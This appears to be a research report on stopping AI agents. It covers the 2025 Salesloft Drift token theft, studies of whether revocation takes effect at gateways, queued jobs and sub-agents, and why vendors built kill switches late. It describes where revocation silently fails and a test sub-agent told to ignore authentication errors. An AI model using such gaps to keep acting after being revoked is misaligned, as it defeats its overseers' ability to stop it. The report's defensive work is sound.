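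Okta's gateway checks both the agent and the person it acts for on every tool call. If the salesperson's assistant had its own identity in Okta, an administrator could deactivate the assistant while she stays signed in and corrects the discounts.

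## The Salesloft Drift breach: revoking one AI product's access everywhere

An Okta administrator can cut off an agent at one company, but in August 2025 two vendors cut off Drift, an AI chat agent, at every company that had connected it to Salesforce, the widely used software for customer records. An attacker had stolen the tokens that gave Drift access to its customers' data. The sales software company Salesloft had bought Drift in 2024.

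### Why Drift held tokens for Salesforce

Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors. Cloudflare, an internet security company, used it to let visitors to its site contact the company (Cloudflare, 2025). According to ChatBot, a competitor, Drift was mainly meant to identify potential buyers and pass them quickly to a salesperson.

Drift was more useful with access to a company's customer records. Suppose a visitor to the wholesaler's website asks at midnight for a price on 500 chairs. A chat agent connected to Salesforce could check whether her employer is already a customer and save the conversation for a salesperson. Nobody is awake to sign in for the agent, so it needs standing access. According to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), an administrator or another user with enough permissions grants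 this access by approving an app's connection, and the app then signs in with OAuth tokens. OAuth is a common standard for letting one program use another without a password.

Drift kept such tokens for all its customers, so anyone who broke into Drift could also get into its customers' systems.

### How the attacker got in

Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, a page of notices to customers. The attacker then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Google analyst Tyler McLellan said a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the attacker access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

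*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. According to Cloudflare, the attacker first signed in to the company's Salesforce data on the evening of 12 August, and over the next few days counted the records and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft.

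| Date in 2025 | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August | Earliest known theft of Salesforce data | Attacker |
| 9 August | Access to a few Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift Email | Attacker |
| 17 August | Bulk copying of Cloudflare's support cases | Attacker |
| 20 August | Revocation of all Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce |
| 23 August | Notice to Cloudflare that the breach affects it | Salesloft and Salesforce |
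| 25 August | Removal of Drift's account and Salesloft's software at Cloudflare | Customer |
| 27 August | Warning that all Drift integrations may be affected | Salesloft |
| 27 August | Drift's connection to Salesforce disabled | Salesforce |
| 28 August | Drift Email's tokens revoked | Google |
| 28 August | All other Salesloft products disconnected from Salesforce | Salesforce |
| 5 September | Drift taken offline | Salesloft |
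| 7 September | Other Salesloft products reconnected | Salesforce and Salesloft |
| 16 September | Drift back online | Salesloft |

The usual victim count comes from Austin Larsen, who told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce described a "small number of customers". Both can be true, because Salesforce has far more than 700 customers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had publicly confirmed by early September that the breach affected them. In November, Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) stated that attackers had compromised applications at more than 700 organisations, a stronger claim than Larsen's "potentially impacted".

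### Revoking the tokens and disabling the connection

Salesloft said in its first notice that it detected the problem and revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce on the same day. Most accounts date this to 20 August, though CyberScoop dates the first alert to the 19th. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both the access and refresh tokens, and Google said the attacks stopped then.

The revocation worked without customers having to do anything or even know about the breach. Cloudflare lost its Drift connection three days before anyone told it why. If Salesloft had asked hundreds of security teams to disconnect Drift themselves, some would probably have taken days to read the message. But the revocation came too late to protect the support cases the attacker had copied from Cloudflare on 17 August.

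Salesloft also made the questionable decision that day to ask administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce straight away, which would give Drift new tokens. Drift's systems weren't yet secure. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. The attacker may never have used the new tokens, but customers who reconnected took a risk they didn't know about.

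According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, the company disabled the connection itself a week later, on 27 August, so signing in again would no longer restore Drift's access. A platform that revokes a product's tokens in an emergency should probably disable the connection at the same time and keep it disabled until the vendor knows how the attacker got in.

### Access that Salesforce couldn't revoke

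Salesloft at first told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem didn't affect them. But on 27 August it confirmed that all Drift integrations could be affected, according to Sophos' *Advisory* (2025). The next day Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, which connected to customers' mailboxes, and had used them on 9 August.

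Google revoked those tokens and disabled Drift's integration with Google Workspace. The tokens had apparently stayed valid for eight days after the Salesforce revocation because Salesforce could cut off access only to its own systems. Salesloft later replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens everywhere.

Some customers had connected Drift to other products with an API key instead. Salesloft couldn't cancel those keys, so it asked customers to cancel them in each product. Drift's settings listed the connected products, but Drift went offline on 5 September, and customers who hadn't copied the list by then presumably had to reconstruct it from other records. A company therefore needs its own inventory of what each product can reach, stored outside that product.

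Customers also couldn't rely on a notification to find out they were affected. Elastic didn't receive one, but investigated anyway and found that Drift Email had exposed one of its email accounts. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, disconnected Drift and then checked which of its own vendors used it. A company that had never bought Drift could still have data in the Salesforce records of a supplier that used it.

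### Secrets inside the copied data

The attacker mainly wanted more credentials. Larsen and colleagues found that the attacker searched the copied records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a good place to look because customers sometimes paste keys or logs into them when asking for help. Most of these secrets were unrelated to Drift, so revoking Drift's tokens did not disable them.

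Google's analysts advised companies to search their Salesforce records for the same kinds of credentials that the attacker had looked for. They suggested searching for "AKIA", the letters at the start of a long-term Amazon key's identifier, and using TruffleHog, a free program that finds credentials in text. Cloudflare had seen the attacker use TruffleHog on 9 August to test whether a Cloudflare token worked. The attacker had a head start of at least six days at Cloudflare.

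Cloudflare built its own scanning tools and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text. It had issued these tokens itself, so it could replace them all, and it saw no suspicious activity with any of them. But only the customer could change a database password they had pasted into the same support case. Cloudflare notified affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the bulk theft.

| What the attacker could have | Who could cancel it |
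|---|---|
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce, for all customers at once |
| Drift Email's tokens for Google Workspace | Google, for all affected accounts |
| API keys that customers gave to Drift | Each customer, in each connected product |
| Cloudflare tokens in support cases | Cloudflare or the customer who used the token |
| Other passwords and keys in support cases | The customer who pasted them, or the service that issued them |
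| Copied names, email addresses and messages | Nobody |

Besides disconnecting Drift, Cloudflare disconnected every other outside product from Salesforce, gave each one new secrets before reconnecting it, and began replacing those secrets every week. Tenable, another security company, also replaced the credentials of connected systems. Help Net Security's *Salesloft drift data breach* reported that most of the companies searched the data and warned customers whose secrets they found, but that it was unclear whether the companies had acted quickly enough.

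Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, as they would have at PocketOS. A chat box for website visitors probably doesn't need to read the full text of a company's support cases.

### Disconnecting Salesloft's other products

On 28 August Salesforce disabled all of Salesloft's products, including the main sales platform, although Salesloft had found no sign of malicious activity there. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), a log of the outage, begins at 15:59 Eastern time with reports of disconnections and sync errors. Salesloft posted the explanation almost three hours later, which suggests Salesforce gave it little warning.

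Salespeople could still send emails and make calls through Salesloft, but Salesloft no longer recorded them in Salesforce. Companies couldn't import records from Salesforce, and some automated tasks stopped. Salesloft's AI agents for researching accounts and personalising emails kept running on the data they had received before the disconnection. If a customer had asked a company on 1 September to stop emailing her, and staff had recorded this only in Salesforce, the email agent could still have prepared a message to her.

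Salesforce restored its connection with Salesloft after ten days, but Salesloft first had to help each customer reconcile its records in the two systems. Martin reports in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks* that Salesforce kept Drift disabled at that point.

Mandiant eventually found only limited reconnaissance in the Salesloft platform and confirmed that the platform was separate from Drift. In hindsight, Salesforce could have left the platform connected, but it had good reason to wait for an independent check because Salesloft had just corrected its first account of which customers were at risk.

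### How a thief differs from a misbehaving agent

The attacker used the stolen tokens directly, with an automated Python tool running on other machines. Drift's language model played no part in the thefts. Ending Drift's process would therefore not have stopped them, and neither would cutting Drift off from its model, the method CrowdStrike's kill switch uses.

Okta also used Drift but was better protected. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attacker tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce data, but Salesforce blocked the request because it came from an IP address that Okta hadn't approved. Okta had already set up this restriction, so it worked even though no one had detected the breach yet. Many other business products don't offer such a restriction, and it might have failed if the attacker had sent the requests from Drift's own servers.

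An address check does little against an agent that makes a bad decision, because the agent connects from its usual address with its own valid token. If Drift had started deleting customer records by itself, Salesloft and Salesforce could still have stopped it by revoking its access. But somebody would have had to notice the deletions first, and an agent's mistakes may look more like normal activity than logins from unfamiliar addresses do.

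Okta used the breach to promote a standard way of revoking tokens across all connected applications. Such a standard might have cut off Drift Email on 20 August instead of the 28th, but only if Salesloft had realised that those tokens were at risk too. It wouldn't have shortened the 12 days between the first known theft and the first revocation, because the delay was in detecting the thefts.

### Gainsight and Klue

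Salesforce has since used the same kind of cut-off at least twice. In November 2025 it revoked all tokens for apps from Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, according to BeyondMachines' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight application tokens after data theft campaign targeting customer Instances*. Delinea's *From Drift to Klue* reports that the attackers apparently got in with access that dated back to the Drift breach, though a later investigation suggested that some of the tokens were several years old. If the link to Drift is right, at least one credential from the Drift breach was still useful months later.

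In June 2026 an attacker stole tokens from Klue, which sells information about business competitors. Salesforce disabled Klue's integration on 17 June, according to ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026). But the stolen tokens also covered other companies' services, including HubSpot, Zoom and Google Drive, according to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*. Salesforce had no control over those services.

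The attacker seems to have entered Klue with a credential that Klue had created to test an integration and then abandoned without cancelling, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) recommends that companies list every key and token, with its location and expiry date, and disable integrations they no longer use. Drift's customers now have a reason to do this, because the product's owner announced in March 2026 that it would phase Drift out, according to Demand Gen Report's *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration* (2026). Removing the chat box from a website does not cancel the API keys behind it.

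## Proving that a revocation took effect

Google reported that the thefts from Salesforce stopped after Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens. A company that revokes its own agent's access often has only a success message in the administrator's console as evidence that the revocation worked. That message may mean only that the identity provider has recorded the change. The systems the agent uses may not have received the change yet, and jobs the agent has already handed over may still be waiting to run.

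### Six stages of a revocation

Suppose the wholesaler's agents reach their tools through eight gateways. To save time, each gateway remembers which agents have permission and doesn't ask the identity provider at every call. When an administrator revokes the sales agent's access, the identity provider sends a signed notice to two receivers, and each receiver passes it on to four gateways. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide this process into six stages, numbered from C0 to C5:

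| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The identity provider has recorded the revocation | No other system knows about it |
| C1 | The notice is in the queue for sending | It may not arrive |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | The receiver may not have saved it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and saved the notice | It may not reach the gateways |
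| C4 | Every gateway has applied the block and returned a receipt | The agent may have changed something before the block, or despite it |
| C5 | Nothing the agent tried has taken effect during a set period | The agent may use a gateway missing from the list, or act later |

Under this scheme, a company can call the revocation complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. The stages in between are signs of progress.

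A record that a company sent a stop order doesn't show that every system received or applied it, according to Abak (2026) in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, a draft for the internet's main standards body. Abak adds that a missing acknowledgement doesn't prove the order failed to arrive, because the acknowledgement may have been lost on the way back.

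### A notice that arrived but went no further

Liu and colleagues rented 16 servers from Amazon to test the gap between C3 and C4. Eight ran gateways. The other eight ran Keycloak (an open-source identity provider) and its database, the two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that made the agent's calls, and a program that caused the fault.

Each round of the test consisted of ending a real Keycloak session and then attempting 225 tool calls with the revoked permission. Each call would create a file or add a database row if it got through. The files and rows were counted directly, because a faulty gateway might also misreport what it had allowed.

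When the revocation notice was delivered normally, none of the 225 calls succeeded. The next test blocked only the traffic from one receiver to its four gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and saved the notice, so the delivery looked successful from Keycloak's side. But 112 of the 225 calls succeeded, and each created its file or row. Once the fault was removed, the four gateways received the notice and again no calls succeeded.

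The test gave the same counts in all 30 runs on each of two separately built sets of servers. This is expected because the 112 successful calls were exactly the ones assigned to the four cut-off gateways. If the fault had cut off only one gateway, about 28 calls would have succeeded. The result shows what happens when a receiver can't pass on a notice, but not how often receivers fail this way.

These calls came from a fixed list, whereas a real agent reacts to a refusal, so Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent using the small model GPT-4.1 mini. It ran ten tasks involving files and databases. In each run, they revoked the agent's permission just after its first tool call.

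| | Block enforced | Notice saved but not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with further calls | 17 | 18 |
| Further calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The agent made about two calls per run when the gateway refused them, compared with 19 when it didn't, apparently because it gave up quickly. In three of the runs with an enforced block, it made no further calls. Those runs can't show whether the block worked, and Liu and colleagues counted them separately.

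### Why earlier confirmations can't settle the matter

Liu and colleagues prove that better records from the identity provider and the receivers can't solve the problem.

Suppose the wholesaler revokes an agent's access on Monday and again on Tuesday. The receivers save the notice both times. All eight gateways apply it on Monday, but on Tuesday one gateway never gets it, and the agent changes a price. The records up to C3 are identical on both days, so a program that reads only those records must give the same answer for both. If it reports that the agent has stopped, it is wrong on Tuesday, and if it doesn't report this, it can't confirm that Monday's revocation worked.

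The company needs evidence from the gateways and the systems behind them, or a stronger guarantee, for example that every gateway fails closed when it loses contact with its receiver. More detail about the early stages doesn't help, because it could be the same on both days.

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that collects this evidence. A company first specifies the gateways, the calls to watch and the length of the observation period. The monitor then returns one of four results: complete, partly enforced, not enough evidence, or violated. If the agent changes something during the period, the result stays "violated" even if a gateway that had not yet confirmed the block does so a minute later, so that a late confirmation can't hide the damage.

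A test compared the monitor with two simpler rules on eight cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that accepted a saved notice (C3) as proof was wrong in the other seven. A rule that waited for every gateway's receipt (C4) was wrong in five, because some cases lacked evidence about the effects or included an action that had gone through. The monitor got all eight right. Since its designers also wrote the cases, the test mainly illustrates why receipts alone aren't enough.

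The company also needs a way to repair a failed delivery. Receivers can ask Keycloak for missed notices, which worked when a receiver used this method from the start. But this can't recover a notice that a receiver acknowledged and then failed to pass on, because Keycloak has already removed it from the list of pending notices. So the repair has to begin with the missing gateway receipt.

In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, a fifth of which missed the direct notice, gateways that could get the notice from their neighbours allowed an average of 0.9 calls each after the revocation. Gateways that regularly checked a central log allowed 50.5. Sharing the notice between neighbours took about eight messages per gateway, compared with six for checking the log. When half the gateways missed the direct notice, sharing took 9.5 messages per gateway, more than the limit Liu and colleagues had set in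 advance. For a company with a few dozen gateways, the extra messages would probably be a small burden. The company can pause the agent's riskiest tools until the receipts arrive.

### A queued job and a shared worker

Receipts from all eight gateways don't cover an action that no longer passes through any of them. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a remote worker, a program that carries out jobs for two separate authorities.

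At the wholesaler, this could be a program that books delivery vans for both the sales department and the warehouse. One afternoon the sales agent reserves a van and queues a message telling the worker to confirm the booking at 18:00. At 17:00 an administrator cancels the agent's run, revokes its token and sees its process exit. All three confirmations are accurate, but the worker still confirms the booking at 18:00 because the queue accepted the message while the token was valid.

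The administrator could shut down the worker, but then the warehouse couldn't book vans either. If the administrator leaves the worker running, it will also finish the sales job, and the warehouse's permission may appear to cover that job.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, offer an exact rule for deciding which agents should lose their permission. They draw each delegation as an arrow from one agent to another. An agent keeps its permission as long as at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as a department head. If G is the whole network and e is the arrow that the company withdraws, then:

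agents to stop = agents reachable in G − agents reachable in G without e

If both sales and the warehouse authorise the van worker, withdrawing the authorisation from sales stops no agents, because the warehouse still authorises the worker. A command to stop everything below the sales agent would wrongly stop the worker and any sub-agents it had started. A command that covers only the wholesaler's own agents can stop too few. If only sales had authorised the worker, and the worker had delegated a task to a freight company's agent, that agent would keep running when it should stop.

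Revocation can also fail when a company withdraws two permissions at once. Suppose sales and the warehouse both withdraw the permissions they gave the worker. If the software calculates each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the other permission remains, so the worker keeps running with no valid permission. The software has to remove both permissions before it checks which agents are still authorized. *VERA* examined 25 LangGraph test set-ups, and in 13 of them at least one agent had more than one source of authority, as the worker does here. The selection wasn't meant to represent companies in general.

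### How to close every path from one authority

The path rule decides who keeps permission, but it doesn't deal with the message already in the queue. Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that does. In the van example, it would work like this:

1. The wholesaler permanently records that the sales agent's authority has ended. From then on, nobody can obtain new permissions from it.
2. Each connected system lists what still depends on that authority, including queued messages, timers, reservations, credentials and sub-agents.
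3. Each system that carries out actions installs a "fence", a check at the last point where it can still refuse. The booking system now rejects any booking that relies on the ended authority, however long ago the agent queued it.
4. The systems account for every item on their lists. An item may have finished, run into the fence or moved to another authority.
5. The wholesaler matches every message that one system sent with a record of its arrival, rejection or expiry at another.

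A job can move to another authority only if that authority's own permission is current and sufficient by itself, and the job stays exactly the same. The warehouse couldn't take over the van booking, for example, if the booking needed approval from both departments. These conditions prevent the sales agent's leftover work from continuing under another department's name. The warehouse's own bookings continue throughout.

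Empty queues on the sales server and the booking system don't prove that no work remains, because a message may still be travelling between them. Matching messages sent against messages received would reveal it, but this step is easy to overlook.

The procedure ends with one of three verdicts, which in plain words are "stopped", "not stopped" and "cannot tell". It returns "stopped" only when every fence is in place and every item is accounted for. If a job could still act, the verdict is "not stopped". If a system doesn't respond or can't show what is in its queue, the verdict is "cannot tell", and waiting longer doesn't change it to "stopped".

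With only two verdicts, the software would have to treat a silent system as either safe or dangerous. The third verdict also helps the administrator decide what to do next. The administrator has a particular job to find and close if the verdict is "not stopped", but has to restore contact with the silent system or isolate it if the verdict is "cannot tell".

Even after a verdict of "stopped", someone has to cancel any van that the booking system confirmed before it installed the fence.

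### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure with 17 cases on a local system, using harmless records in place of real bookings. In the most informative cases, a worker scheduled an action, acknowledged an order to cancel it, and then tried to carry it out anyway. Khan had found similar late actions inside agent frameworks.

| Control | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Went through both times |
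| Authority ended, no fence | 1 | Went through |
| Authority ended, fence installed | 2 | Refused both times |
| The same, after a restart or with an outdated program | 2 | Refused both times |

The worker had scheduled the action before anyone intervened, so the fence is the only plausible reason for the refusals. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checking program confirmed every result. It also rejected 44 falsified records, even though Zhu and Wang had recalculated the checksums so that the records looked intact.

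They didn't test the procedure on any real queue, booking service or identity provider. Their proof that it never wrongly reports "stopped" also assumes that the company has registered every path an agent's work can take. If a registered system can't install a fence, the procedure reports "cannot tell", which is inconvenient but safe. A system the company forgot to register is more dangerous, because the procedure may report "stopped" while a job is still waiting there. The monitor that Liu, Yu and Zhang built has the same weakness, since it watches only the gateways on its list.

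Both methods therefore depend on a good inventory and on cooperation from vendors. A company that tried Zhu and Wang's procedure today would probably get "cannot tell" for much of its business software, because few products are likely to offer a suitable fence. The list of items to account for is still useful to an administrator who has to check them by hand.

### Simpler safeguards for sub-agents

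A company can get some protection without a formal proof. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how sub-agents can keep running unseen after a company shuts down the agent supervising them. They recommend that a supervisor pass the shutdown order to every sub-agent it has started, and that each sub-agent do the same.

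This works for an orderly shutdown, but if the supervisor crashes or an administrator ends its process abruptly, it may never send the order. So Reid and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a fixed lifespan. If the wholesaler's mailer sends one email every ten seconds and shuts down after 30 minutes, it can send at most 180 of its 400 emails, even if everyone has forgotten about it. Limits on the number of sub-agents and on their calls would reduce the damage further. The lifespan has to suit the job, though, or useful agents will stop halfway through.

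Another option is a credential that lapses unless the parent agent keeps renewing it. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) proposes that a parent send its sub-agents a signed, timestamped signal, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds. A sub-agent must present a recent heartbeat with each request. The receiving system checks the signature and the time, and refuses a heartbeat more than about 30 seconds old. It doesn't need to contact the identity provider or rely on a revocation notice that could get lost.

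The longest time that a sub-agent can continue after its parent stops is:

longest delay ≤ maximum heartbeat age + interval between heartbeats + clock error

With accurate clocks, this gives 30 + 10 = 40 seconds. Okta's gateway can be faster, but ordinary access tokens often last much longer.

Deochake, who works for the security company SentinelOne, tested the idea with five sub-agents that used a live model. After he stopped their parent, the sub-agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended. At that rate, they could have made about 14,000 in an hour. With heartbeats set to cut them off within 20 seconds, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. In another test, with 49 agents on four levels, stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

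He also told one sub-agent to ignore all authentication errors and carry on. It then tried ten more calls, but the receiving system refused them all.

Heartbeats also have drawbacks. If the network loses heartbeats, receiving systems may refuse sub-agents that are working properly. In Deochake's simulation, losing 10 percent of heartbeats caused receiving systems to refuse 0.15 percent of legitimate requests. A stricter age limit of ten seconds raised this to 1.11 percent. A receiving system whose clock runs 30 seconds slow extends the longest delay from 40 to 70 seconds. If a thief steals the parent's signing key, they can keep producing valid heartbeats until the instruction to reject that key reaches every receiving system, which brings back the delivery problem.

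The company also has to stop the parent, because a misbehaving parent that keeps running will keep signing. A missing heartbeat also doesn't cancel a job that another system has already accepted. The van booking would still go ahead at 18:00 unless the booking system required a fresh heartbeat then.

Some systems use heartbeats only to report whether an agent is running, which is much weaker evidence that a revocation took effect. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a server marks an agent as unreachable after two and a half intervals without a signal, or 150 seconds for an agent that reports every minute. But the agent may only have lost its connection to the status server, and could still be changing prices.

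### A drill that checks the effects

A company can find many of these gaps with a drill that takes a morning. The wholesaler could make a test copy of the sales agent, with its own identity, a test mailbox and a test database. The copy should use the same kinds of gateways, queues and schedulers as the real agent. Before the drill, the team checks that the copy's actions work, so that it doesn't credit the revocation with stopping an action that never worked.

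| What the test agent sets up | What should happen after the revocation |
|---|---|
| A script that adds a database row through each gateway every ten seconds | New rows stop |
| A queued message that adds a row after 20 minutes | The database refuses the row |
| A scheduled job that sends a test email after an hour | The mail system refuses the email |
| A sub-agent on another server | Its calls fail, and it shuts down when its lifespan ends |
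| A shared worker that also has a job from the warehouse | The warehouse's job continues |

An administrator revokes the test agent's access at 10:00. The team records when the console reports success, when the last gateway confirms the block and when the last change appears in the database or mailbox. The agent's script has to keep trying to make changes throughout, because if it stops by itself, the team can't tell whether the revocation worked. Liu, Yu and Zhang had this problem in three runs in which their agent made no further calls.

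The team keeps watching until the longest-lived token has expired and every delayed job has come due. With one-hour tokens and an email scheduled for 11:00, it might watch until 11:30. It then repeats the drill with one gateway cut off from updates. Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults like this deliberately when testing groups of agents. If the console still reports complete success, the administrators know they can't rely on that message in an emergency.

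Suppose the console reports success two seconds after 10:00 and the last row from the script appears at 10:04, but another row appears at 10:20 because the queued message got through. The result is then "not stopped". The wholesaler could change the queue's worker to recheck the agent's permission just before each job, then repeat the drill.

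## Why vendors were slow to build these controls

In August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce could cut Drift off from every customer's records, but a company that wanted to stop all its own agents had few products to choose from. Most of the controls in this timeline arrived in 2026, after agents had spread through workplaces.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | OpenAI releases Codex CLI, and Anthropic makes Claude Code generally available |
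| May 2025 | Microsoft previews Entra identities for agents |
| July 2025 | Malicious release of Amazon Q Developer |
| August 2025 | Theft of Drift's tokens |
| November 2025 | Steinberger publishes the future OpenClaw, and Microsoft announces Agent 365 |
| March 2026 | Cisco and Palo Alto Networks show agent controls at RSAC |
| April–May 2026 | Okta for AI Agents and Agent 365 go on sale, and ServiceNow demonstrates its kill switch |
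| June 2026 | Companies can require a range of Claude Code versions |
| By 10 September 2026 | MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has an "Agent Kill Switch" |
| 28–29 September 2026 | NVIDIA launches its Open Agent Safety Platform, and OpenClaw Enterprise opens for pilots |
| 3 November 2026 | CrowdStrike launches its AI Kill Switch |
| December 2026 | Okta's gateway begins rejecting deactivated agents within seconds |

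MuleSoft's switch can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). It blocks the credentials the agent needs. NVIDIA's platform confines each agent to a sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine one that tries to leave.

At least five reasons could explain the delay. Vendors' statements partly support two of them: agents began as personal tools, and security firms can sell the controls separately. The other three are inferences from how the products and the market work.

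### Agents that began as personal tools

OpenClaw has no company console because it is designed for "one trusted operator", according to its developers' documentation. On that account, the missing console is more a design choice than a delay.

Claude Code and Codex CLI also began as programs that a developer starts in a terminal. The developer can watch the agent work and close the window if it goes wrong, so vendors may have thought a remote switch was unnecessary, though this is an inference.

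The explanation that agents began as personal tools works less well for those that vendors built for companies. Microsoft designed Copilot Studio for business customers, who often already used Entra and Intune, yet some of its agents had no dedicated identity until Microsoft began moving them to the new system in September 2026. A personal origin can explain why an agent's first release lacked central controls, but not why they were still missing after the vendor had started selling to companies. Anthropic added Claude Code to its business subscriptions in August 2025, but customers could not require a version until ten months later.

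### Missing identity standards

Suppose a salesperson at the wholesaler asks the sales agent to contact some customers, and the sales agent passes the job to the mailer. The mail system should be able to check that the salesperson authorised the sales agent, that the sales agent authorised the mailer, and that the mailer has no more access than the salesperson. It should also be able to check whether anyone in that chain has withdrawn permission.

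Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, drafts and guidelines in April 2026 and concluded that no single standard covers an agent's identity from creation to removal. They rated only one, the paired WIMSE and SPIFFE, as ready for use. SPIFFE can prove which program is making a request, but not what that program has permission to do. OAuth handles a single handover of permission well, but not a chain of them. The Model Context Protocol deliberately leaves identity out of scope.

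Companies have mostly relied on older methods. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys. This limits how precisely a vendor's off switch can target agents.

Governments have been slow too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, but later that year an opinion piece in CyberScoop criticized the center for still not having finished its security standards for agents.

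However, Microsoft and Okta released their products without waiting for a complete standard. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocols for agent communication and identity as "maturing quickly", and Entra Agent ID as part of an increasingly capable set of tools. The paper is about half a year newer than the assessment by Otsuka and colleagues, so some of the gaps may have narrowed.

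Many useful controls also don't need a shared standard. OpenAI could add a minimum version requirement to Codex CLI, or a command that ends a session, without agreeing on anything with Microsoft. Missing standards are therefore a poor explanation for gaps inside a single vendor's product, though they are a good explanation for why one company's console has trouble stopping another company's agents.

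### Several vendors in one agent

In *The Law of Stop*, a study of laws on halting AI, Perez (2026) lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent. The model provider usually controls the model and the servers it runs on. The company using the agent controls its connections to tools, and either that company or a cloud operator controls the server that runs the harness. A chip maker or regulator controls the processors that run the model, and a utility or data centre supplies the electricity.

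No vendor controls all six, so none can promise a complete stop unless the others cooperate, and each can reasonably see part of the problem as someone else's job.

Perez compares this with the Conficker worm, which began infecting computers in November 2008. Containing it required antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names to cooperate voluntarily. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

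Perez also studied reports of AI harm to find out what had prevented people from stopping the systems. Two language models classified about 1,400 incidents, of which 1,213 remained in the analysis. In 632 of these, the system could in principle have been stopped, but nobody had the means or authority to do it. Legal authority was usually what was missing (506 cases), but for highly autonomous systems it was usually the technology (30 of 35 cases).

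That last result fits the idea that nobody had built the necessary controls, but it is weak evidence about agents in offices. Only six of the 30 systems were software agents, and most of the others were vehicles or robots. Perez also cautions that the two models agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what stopped it.

Divided control explains why nobody sells one switch for everything, but not why vendors left gaps in the parts they did control. Microsoft makes Copilot Studio, Entra, Intune, Windows and Azure, so it controls more of the parts than almost anyone, yet administrators still get different stop controls for different agents. OpenAI supplies both Codex and its models but still gives companies no command to end a Codex session on a laptop.

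### Controls as a separate product

A maker of agents might leave out a control if it expects a security company to sell one, and security companies do see a market. Sanjay Beri, chief executive of the security company Netskope, said businesses need their own kill switch because "nobody is going to come and save them" (Alspach, 2026, *Netskope CEO Sanjay Beri*). He told the firms that resell and install such products that the need for AI controls is a huge opportunity for them. The kill switch he described could revoke an agent's identity or stop its activity on the computer or network, which is roughly what security companies already sell.

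His statements show that a security vendor hopes to profit from the gap, but not that Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft left it open for that reason. Some agent makers have built controls themselves, such as Claude Code's required versions, and Cisco offers DefenseClaw for free.

The prospect of sales may even have brought some controls to market sooner. CrowdStrike, for example, added its kill switch within about two months. But security companies could also have made money from a kill switch in 2025, and most of them didn't have one ready either. The profit motive probably explains who built the controls and what customers pay for them better than it explains why the controls came late.

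### Customers who deployed first

Vendors tend to build what customers insist on before signing a contract. In the NewCore survey, two in three leaders could not cut off an agent in one step, yet their companies were using agents. The shared API keys that Otsuka and colleagues mention suggest the same priorities, because a shared key is quick to set up but awkward to revoke.

Many agents never went through a purchasing process. If an accountant downloads OpenClaw on her own, the IT department has no chance to ask the developers for a kill switch. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations have unapproved agents in use, though this is their understanding, not a survey result.

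Evidence also suggests that customers did want control. Lin acknowledged when announcing OpenClaw Enterprise that most IT departments ban such agents by default, which is a fairly clear sign to developers that companies want more control. The rapid growth of Agent 365's registry suggests that companies would use a central list once a vendor sold one, although many of the agents were registered automatically.

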